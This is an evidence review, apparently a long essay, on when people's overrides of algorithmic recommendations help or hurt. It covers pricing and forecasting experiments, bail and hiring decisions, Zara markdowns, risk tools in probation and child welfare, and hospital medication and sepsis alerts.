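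Over eight working days, the experiment randomly varied whether the salesperson saw her model's price when preparing more than 2,000 price quotes. She could accept that price, adjust her own towards it or ignore it. Profits on quotes with a recommendation were 11 per cent higher than on those without one, or about 11 dollars more for each product in an order. The experiment measured the value of giving advice that people may override. Because the company never blocked overrides, the experiment could not show whether the overrides themselves helped.

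Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used a simulation to answer that question. They estimated how likely clients were to accept different prices, and calculated that using the model's price for every quote would raise expected profit by 4.9 per cent compared with the salespeople's own prices. The gain rose to 7.8 per cent when a second model assigned each quote to either the pricing model or the salesperson, depending on which it predicted would price it better. Salespeople kept the more complex orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. These gains are weaker evidence than the 11 per cent from the live test because they depend on the demand estimates being right. But they fit the car-parts results, where people also did best on the cases least like the software's past data.

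### Case assignment and recruiting

Discretion can be valuable outside retail too. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which cases. Randomly chosen analysts received lists made by an algorithm instead, and the share of cases they finished on time was 5 percentage points lower. Separately, the researchers added suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points.

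In all these settings, the people had something useful to add. Whether they make the effort to look for it may depend on how good the software is. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment from around 2022, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some had no AI, and the others received recommendations from a system they knew to be perfect, good or less accurate. The recruiters had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their answers because the applications came from real people whose test scores he had.

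His model explains why a better tool might produce worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter can always reach the right answer by checking an application carefully, but the effort costs her as much as a tenth of a correct decision is worth. If she expects the AI to be right 85 per cent of the time, checking is worthwhile, and she makes no mistakes. If she expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time, she saves herself the effort and makes five mistakes in every 100 decisions. She is better off with the better tool, but her employer isn't. (A perfect tool would remove the problem, since there would be nothing left to catch.)

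The recruiters behaved much as the model predicts. Those with higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications, were more likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically, and assessed applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Most of the effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the lower-quality AI's advice but did worse than their inexperienced colleagues when they had the better AI. Some of that must have come from overriding too much, because every override of the perfect system was a mistake by definition.

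Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from a less accurate tool. Deliberately buying one would be odd, though, and a firm could first try other ways to keep people attentive, such as paying more for correct decisions. The recruiters also knew more about their tool's accuracy than most professionals do, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The experiment does show that software's accuracy when used alone is not enough to predict how well people will decide with it.

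### Short tests and unchanged incentives

Most of these experiments judged overrides by what happened soon afterwards. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation on Zalando's pricing, describes software that aims to maximise profit over a year, but the experiments lasted about two weeks. Category managers sometimes discount a product because the company has too much of it, and the benefit of clearing winter coats in January might not appear until the company avoids a bigger markdown in March. A two-week test could therefore make such an override look worse than it was. This is less of a problem for the 2020 car-parts trial because it ran for a year.

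Short tests also don't measure what the software learns from an override. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a modelling paper by Maxime Cohen and others, points out that managers' prices change the sales data the algorithm uses to update its recommendations. If a manager tries a discount that the algorithm would never have chosen, the company finds out how customers respond to it. That knowledge might be worth more than the profit lost on the product, though an override made for no good reason could also make the algorithm's recommendations worse.

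The retail tools were forecasting and statistical systems that produced numbers. A language model can also give reasons for its recommendation, which might help a manager notice a mistake or might persuade her not to make a good override. The retail results don't show which is more likely.

The largest gap is that these companies varied the software's advice or whether an override took effect, but not what a manager stood to gain or lose by overriding. Their results therefore apply to overrides made under whatever incentives the managers already had. Records from a car-parts retailer suggest that such incentives matter. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who chose stock for both company-owned and independent stores. Only 7 per cent of their overrides for company stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with 37 per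 cent for independent stores, whose owners preferred to hold less. Those reductions led to worse decisions because the managers often left out products that would probably have sold.

To measure the effect of a deviation penalty, a company would have to randomise both the penalty and which proposed overrides take effect. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its managers that failed overrides will count against them in their annual review, then randomly allow or block the overrides proposed by all managers. Comparing the number of proposals in each half would show how many overrides the penalty had deterred. Comparing the profits on the allowed overrides would show whether it had mainly deterred bad overrides or good ones.

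## Decision records of judges, managers and caseworkers

Courts have records of what the software recommended, what the judge decided and, for some defendants, what happened next. They could hardly block judges' overrides at random, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts. But if cases are assigned to judges largely by chance, the judges' caseloads will be similar, and lasting differences in their results will reflect how they decide. Where cases aren't assigned this way, researchers have to find other ways to compare decisions in similar cases.

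### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large American city. They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

The tool was a points system that the city used from 2016 until early 2020. It gave points for facts such as a defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turned them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Either event counts as misconduct. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for new arrests, about 16 per cent of the 37,855 cases. The judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations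 to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice switched to detention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also found that recommendations in themselves change bail decisions.

A judge may override only because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. To set such differences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85 per cent of her defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would have followed from releasing the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The cost of her discretion is then

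Δ = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>,

where each *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but draws the line elsewhere, gets a Δ of zero.

Selective labels make the second term hard to calculate. Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so their behaviour on release is unknown. Depending on what one assumes about it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random at any given time.

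Suppose three judges receive similar groups of defendants with low risk scores. The first releases 80 per cent of her group, and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct. The second releases 90 per cent, with a misconduct rate of 13 per cent, and the third releases 95 per cent, with a rate of 13.5 per cent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 per cent for all low-scoring defendants, including those the three judges detained. The researchers repeated this calculation for a series of score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

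The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the extension is short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The overall averages are consistent with this estimate. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. The defendants the judges jailed were therefore, if anything,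 less risky than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have raised total misconduct, from about 13.2 to 14.7 defendants in every 100, because more people would have been free to commit it.

Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the estimated misconduct rate in a judge's earlier cases was 1 percentage point above the algorithm's, the rate in her later cases was on average about 0.7 points above it.

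### What set the better judges apart

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group had misconduct rates that were on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's were 3.5 points above. They put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that she did worse than the algorithm. The stronger group therefore probably includes some judges who didn't beat it.

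The two groups overrode the algorithm's recommendations about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges and several characteristics tested, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

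The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not use. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained the algorithm's scores and some of this extra information, such as details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. Its predictions reflect how each group usually responded to those facts, but not how judges departed from that pattern in particular cases. If both groups had always decided as predicted, their defendants' misconduct rates would have been nearly identical and slightly above the algorithm's. The actual rates were lower than this for the stronger judges and higher for the weaker ones.

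Compared with the stronger judges, the weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helps much in predicting misconduct. They were also more willing to release defendants whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors do predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' release rates hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues found that, across all judges, the additional detentions fell mainly on low-risk defendants and did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those released. They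 attribute the reaction to judges overestimating risks that come easily to mind. Fear of blame could have the same effect, since the case would remind a judge that a released defendant may be arrested for a serious crime, and the records cannot separate the two explanations.

The stronger judges also set money bail less often and more often attached other conditions to release, such as drug treatment or supervision. With similar defendants, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. This makes it less certain that they were better at predicting misconduct. If these conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage came from the conditions they set after deciding to release defendants. The algorithm's benchmark doesn't allow it to reduce misconduct in this way. Setting effective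 conditions would still be a good reason to leave such judges some discretion, but it is a different skill from spotting the algorithm's errors.

### Limiting all judges or only some

The judges' decisions were unusually easy to evaluate because the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may have several aims, so the same comparison would count some of their justified overrides as errors. Even bail judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, but 91 per cent still did worse than the algorithm when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society.

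Holding the release rate fixed also leaves out whether the court detains too many people. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save society $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and gain about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, before subtracting the cost of the extra misconduct. By these estimates, the number of people detained matters far more than whether a judge or an algorithm chooses them.

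A ban on overrides would lower the average misconduct rate by 2.4 points, but it would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm. The two groups' averages imply that the weaker judges handled roughly 78 per cent of the cases. Banning overrides only for those judges would lower the rate by about 2.7 points, roughly 0.3 points more than a full ban. That extra 0.3 points is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the court can tell which judges improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that, even with more than three years of records.

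A court that could not rank its judges could still change what they consider. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and giving them regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. They support the first idea partly with a survey of 28 judges, in which the stronger judges reported giving more weight to defendants' finances, mental health and drug use, and less to race. Nobody has tested whether weaker judges would improve if they adopted these priorities.

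The case for discretion may also weaken as tools improve. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model from the same inputs as the points system, and it lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points. The share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90 per cent with the points system to 95 per cent with the model.

### Hiring against a test

Because companies rarely assign decisions at random, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compares managers who worked at the same location and chose from similar pools of applicants. The managers hired for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work, at 15 firms. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their job performance. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever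 they preferred.

Introducing the test made new workers stay about a quarter longer. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first several weeks were usually paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against the test. For each person hired, they counted the better-scoring applicants who were available but not hired. They then divided the total by the highest total possible in that pool to get an exception rate. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, so the count is 2. Hiring all three reds would have given the highest possible count, 21, because each would have been hired ahead of seven better-scoring applicants. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/21, or about 10 per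 cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, a one standard deviation higher rate of exceptions to the test went with hires staying about 6 per cent less time in the job. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

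A manager might also make many exceptions because the green applicants in her pools were weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but hired later, which partly overcomes the selective labels problem. Greens who had to wait stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence was stronger for reds. Greens who had to wait stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who had to wait stayed about 12 per cent longer. This comparison still excludes everyone the firms never hired.

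The records also leave out job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow one, she has followed the test, but the hire looks like an exception in the data. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this should happen less often.

Time in the job is a narrow measure of worker quality, and it favours the test, which the vendor promoted as a way to reduce turnover. A manager might reasonably choose someone who will leave sooner but work faster. However, in the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the workers, managers with high exception rates did not hire more productive people. Neither measure would show whether an employee calms angry customers or helps colleagues, though most of these jobs involved little teamwork.

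Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions by the managers who make the most. A cap on everyone's exceptions would be easier to administer, but it rests on the assumption that frequent overriding is a sign of poor judgment. That was true of these managers, but the bail judges' override rates did not predict how well they decided. Even in hiring, the worse results of frequent overriders do not show that a cautious manager's rare exceptions were mistakes, or that she would do better with none. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limits could demoralise managers and would do harm where some have valuable private information, which they think is more likely in skilled jobs.

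### Adjustments to demand forecasts

People who adjust sales forecasts are easier to evaluate, because a company usually learns how much it sold whichever forecast it used. It can then compare both the software's forecast and the person's with actual sales. This comparison is less reliable when a product sells out, since nobody knows how much more customers would have bought. Adjusting a forecast is not quite the same as overriding a recommended action, but the company orders or produces stock based on the adjusted forecast.

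*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The companies' software used conventional statistical methods. At the three companies other than the retailer, staff adjustments to the software's forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments generally improved accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it.

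Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 units and the company sells 580. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

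They attribute the success of large adjustments to something like a deviation penalty. They think planners make big changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small changes carry little risk, and some planners seemed to make them just to show that they were doing their job. If this is right, fear of blame prevented some poor adjustments. The records can't show how many good ones it also prevented, because a planner who held back left no adjustment to evaluate. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty can make the remaining overrides look better while reducing their total value.

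When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the average error went from 32 to 65 per cent. But they were often trying to estimate how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is higher than expected sales. A planner who changed a forecast of 500 units to 550 might have been right about the stock and still have made the sales forecast less accurate. A manager who looked only at the accuracy figures might have banned adjustments that served a real purpose. However, the planners called both the sales estimate and the stock estimate "forecasts", so colleagues could easily confuse them, and they had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

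Later data mostly fit the pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were especially likely to help. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Company experiments have had mixed results: overrides lowered average profitability in Kesavan and Kushwaha's 2020 car-parts trial, while changes to forecasts raised it in the later spare-parts experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. A company therefore has good reason to check its own records before assuming that its staff are typical.

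These results suggest limiting certain kinds of adjustment, which would avoid having to rank people. A ban on all upward changes would be too crude, since planners sometimes know about a promotion that the software's forecast leaves out. A company could instead require a recorded reason for upward changes, or correct for the usual optimism. Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical correction for bias improved adjusted forecasts. Such a correction would let planners contribute what they know while removing some of the predictable error.

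### Zara's markdowns

A company may also want to know why people override its software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied records from seven clearance sales at Zara, where one manager in each country decided on price cuts, helped by a small committee. The software recommended prices to maximise revenue over the whole sale. It raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010.

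Before the software, managers had judged prices largely by how soon the stock would run out, and had merged price categories to save work. They kept both habits after it was introduced. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week needed to sell the remaining stock raised the probability of an override by 2.3 per cent and the size of the change by 10.8 per cent. Slow sales do not always justify a deeper discount. If a coat will sell steadily at 60 euros until the sale ends, cutting the price to 40 sells the stock sooner but may bring in less money.

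Each additional price a manager had to set raised the probability of an override by 6.8 per cent in these countries. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the software slightly more when they had more prices to set. A heavy workload can evidently lead people to fall back on old shortcuts or to accept the software's recommendation, so an override does not always mean that someone has thought hard about a case.

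Zara responded by changing what managers saw. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on adherence. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, adherence among franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the changes also helped increase overall revenue.

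Adherence is a poor measure of decision quality, because a manager who overrides less may be abandoning good overrides as well as bad ones. The pilot showed that the software was useful on average, but not that every override was a mistake. The link with stock levels is better evidence of a problem, because it shows managers returning to an old rule instead of responding to something new about a product. This link supports giving managers better information before taking away their discretion, especially since Zara had chosen to let them depart from the recommendations.

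### Offender categories and faulty child-welfare scores

In probation and prison services, an officer may use a risk tool to place an offender in a category such as low, medium or high, then move him to a different one. Criminologists call this a professional override. The file contains both categories, so researchers can check which better predicts reoffending. Stephen Wormith and colleagues did this in Canada in 2012, Thomas Cohen and colleagues in American federal probation in 2016, and Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent in Canada in 2018. In all three studies, the final categories predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original ones.

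Such a comparison treats every reoffence as equally important. Officers often raise the category of sex offenders, perhaps because a new offence would be especially serious rather than because they think it likely. An accuracy test counts that as an error. The override can also change the outcome, since a higher category usually brings closer supervision. That supervision may prevent an offence, which makes a sound override look mistaken. It may also uncover an offence that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, making a poor override look sound. These results therefore make a better case for recording likelihood and seriousness separately than for stopping all officers from using their judgment.

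In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their discretion well. The screeners use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some reports. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

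The researchers compared the displayed scores with what a working tool would have shown, not with what later happened to the children. Their result shows that screeners could often recognise a malfunction, but not that they could improve on the tool when it worked properly. Someone might be good at the first task and bad at the second, because a score that plainly contradicts the file is much easier to notice than a small error in a plausible score. A ban on overrides could therefore improve the average decision for years and still leave nobody able to step in when the software fails.

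## Clinical records and simulations of overridden advice

Hospitals have the longest record of people overriding software, because prescribing systems log every warning that a clinician dismisses. These warnings come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. Medication alerts mostly apply fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that patients should not take together. Newer tools use models trained on patient data to predict an illness or suggest a dose.

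### How reviewers grade an override

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug rules. An alert fires if, for instance, the drug matches a listed allergy or interacts with something the patient already takes, or if the dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes how clinicians in the intensive care units of one American hospital could override an alert in 2016, either without explanation or by picking a coded reason. Depending on the alert, the choices were "benefit outweighs risk", "does not apply to patient", "patient tolerated before", "per protocol", "will monitor" and "inaccurate warning". Clinicians who picked one of these reasons could not add a comment,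 so they could not record why they thought, for example, that the benefit outweighed the risk.

Months later, reviewers read the patient's chart and grade the override as appropriate or inappropriate, using criteria written in advance. In the 2018 study, overriding an allergy alert counted as inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since, and was not going through desensitisation. Overriding a kidney alert counted as inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the doctor had not adjusted the dose. Two reviewers graded each case separately, and a third settled any disagreement.

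Reviewers judge an override appropriate if the order made sense given the chart, but whether it was justified depends on what the clinician knew when she made it. If a doctor dismisses every alert without reading it, reviewers will still rate the override appropriate whenever the alert was irrelevant.

The two reviewers in the 2018 study gave the same grade 94 per cent of the time. Two people who each called 66 per cent of overrides appropriate at random would agree in 55 per cent of cases. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, divides the reviewers' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.87, which is high. The correction can make a large difference. According to a trade report, HealthExec's *JAMIA*, reviewers who tested a scheme for identifying "justifiable overrides" of kidney-injury alerts in about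 2012 agreed on 85 per cent of 487 alerts, but their reliability was only moderate.

### How often reviewers sided with the clinician

A 2018 study by Nanji and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed American teaching hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, cautions that results from one hospital with an older, home-built system may not apply elsewhere. A 2014 outpatient study covered 157,483 alerts, and its reviewers graded 600 of the overrides. A third study covered 24,231 alerts from a commercial system in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists graded 2,448 of the overrides and agreed 92 per cent of the time.

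| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest share, by alert type | Lowest share, by alert type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 53% | 53% | Allergy, 92% | Kidney function, 12% |
| Hospital inpatients | 73% | About 60% | Duplicate drug, 98% | Kidney function, 2% |
| Intensive care | 89% | 82% | One pair of heart drugs, 100% | Older patients, 14% |

(The 73 per cent covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts.)

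Reviewers were most likely to judge overrides appropriate in the study with the highest override rate. Three studies with different alerts and criteria can't establish a trend, but they are evidence against treating a high override rate as a sign of carelessness. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is a harder test because it sampled eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts from each of the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode most between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers still judged 68 per cent of these overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones included drug combinations that could cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure.

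The share of overrides judged appropriate varies more between types of alert than between settings. At Nanji's hospital, reviewers judged 96.5 per cent of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 2.2 per cent of overrides of drug substitutions suggested because of the patient's kidney function. This is probably because the allergy alerts were usually wrong and the kidney alerts usually right, since the same clinicians are unlikely to have been so careful with one kind of alert and so careless with the other.

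Data from the intensive care units in Boston support this explanation. Their kidney alerts came from the commercial database, and clinicians overrode 97 per cent of them, usually appropriately. About half of the kidney overrides that the pharmacists graded concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the hospital's earlier system had no active alerts. By contrast, clinicians overrode only 2.3 per cent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate. These alerts were apparently right nearly every time, so clinicians had few errors to correct.

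### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, describes how overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss even the alerts that could prevent harm. It gives override rates above 90 per cent for some hospitals, so the problem is not confined to the early systems.

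The Boston hospital replaced its home-built system with the commercial one in May 2015, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found about five times as many alerts and a much higher override rate under the new system. The hospital had spent years tailoring its old alerts to make them more relevant, and lost that work in the change. This loss is a more likely explanation for the higher override rate than doctors suddenly becoming reckless.

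Many irrelevant alerts come from errors in the patient's record. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. By the end of that period, clinicians were overriding 89.7 per cent of alerts. In 38 per cent of cases, the recorded "allergy" was a reaction that did not involve the immune system, such as an upset stomach. A patient who once felt sick after taking morphine could set off an allergy warning at every later operation.

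*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* describes some strange errors. One patient's record listed an allergy to a drug dissolved in salt water, so the software warned against a different drug that also came in salt water. Another patient's reaction to seafood had been entered as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Clinicians overrode 48 allergy alerts as "inaccurate", and reviewers agreed with them in 40 cases. But the clinicians corrected only one of the allergy entries, so the others could set off the same alert for the next doctor. The hospital's old system had let doctors delete a false allergy while overriding the alert, but the new one did not.

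Software can also misread a correct record. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, of which prescribers overrode 88 per cent. Nearly half of the alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. In Boston, this kind of alert often fired because a doctor was replacing one blood thinner with another and the software still counted the first as active. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed.

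Fatigued clinicians can override badly even when most of their overrides are justified. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts matter, and a tired doctor overrides all 90 irrelevant ones and 5 of the 10 that matter. Her override precision, the share of her overrides that are justified, is 90 out of 95, or nearly 95 per cent, but she has overridden half of the alerts that matter. An organisation that wants to know whether clinicians are still reading the alerts should measure how often they override the important ones. It would also have to reduce the number of irrelevant alerts, because disciplining the doctor for her five mistakes would not change how many she receives.

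### Harm after an override

In the Boston intensive-care study, patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides examined. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' grades found 56 injuries in these cases. There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This is the best sign in these studies that the grades measure something important to patients.

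The link is less firm than those rates suggest. Only four of the 56 injuries were definitely due to the drug, and the rest could have had other causes, such as the patient's illness. Most of the injuries involved the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. Reviewers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an injury, while the pharmacists' criteria included the patient's QT interval before the drug. A patient who already had a long interval was therefore probably more likely both to have an override graded inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards, whatever the drug did. In the only life-threatening case, the patient suffered a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later, but had arrived at the hospital with an interval of 535 milliseconds.

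Other reviews found very little harm. An earlier study from the same hospital, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, which were more likely when the override was a mistake. Wong and colleagues found no injuries after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should never take together. With so few cases, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, because even at that rate there is a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none.

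### Facts missing from the chart

A chart records the order, the test results, the listed allergies and usually any serious complication, so it can show that an alert was wrong, for example because the patient took the same drug last week without trouble. It is much weaker evidence that a clinician was wrong. If nothing in the chart supports an override, the doctor may have made a mistake, or she may have known something she didn't write down. Perhaps the patient told her that the "allergy" was only nausea, or a specialist approved the combination in an unrecorded conversation. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* acknowledges that interviews might have revealed such reasons. Two reviewers who agree can still both miss them, because both read the same incomplete chart.

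The coded reasons for overrides add little information. In the Boston intensive-care study, clinicians gave a reason for only 28 per cent of the interaction overrides, and about two-thirds of those reasons were "will monitor". According to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), many of the available reasons commit the clinician to a future action like this, and other staff often can't see them. A doctor may plan a blood test and forget to order it, and the nurse who could remind her doesn't know about the plan. The Boston researchers suggested that choosing "will monitor" should bring up an order for the relevant test. That would help the patient and give a later reviewer something to check.

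Overrides look worse than they were when the record lacks relevant facts, and better when a clinician dismissed an alert unread and happened to be right. The share judged appropriate could therefore be higher or lower than the share that was justified. The share judged appropriate also depends heavily on the reviewers' criteria. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* found none of 15 interaction overrides appropriate, because its rules counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried any risk of the harm in question, however rare. The larger Boston study covered part of the same period, and its totals imply that reviewers judged more than three-quarters of interaction overrides appropriate. The smaller study included only alerts that clinicians had called inaccurate, which may explain part of the gap. But under its rules, a doctor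 who correctly accepted a small risk because the patient was on a heart monitor would still be judged to have acted inappropriately.

In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and interviewed them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts. An observer can see whether someone reads an alert before dismissing it, and an interviewer can ask about reasons that the chart leaves out. But observation and interviews take far more time than reading charts, and people may be more careful when they know someone is watching.

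Override reviews are also limited because they usually examine only the alerts that clinicians rejected. If a doctor withholds a useful painkiller because of a false allergy warning, there is no override to review. These studies can therefore estimate how often clinicians wrongly override an alert, but not how often they wrongly follow one.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. A sepsis alert is a prediction, but hospitals often turn it into a recommendation by specifying the tests and treatments that should follow. Sepsis alerts are harder to judge than allergy alerts because early sepsis looks like many other conditions.

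Older sepsis alerts use simple signs such as a high temperature or a fast heartbeat. *Detecting sepsis*, which compared nurses' judgments with those of doctors and other senior clinicians, reports that about a third of all screenings met these criteria. In almost two-thirds of those, the clinicians did not think an infection was the cause, so dismissing such an alert is often the right decision.

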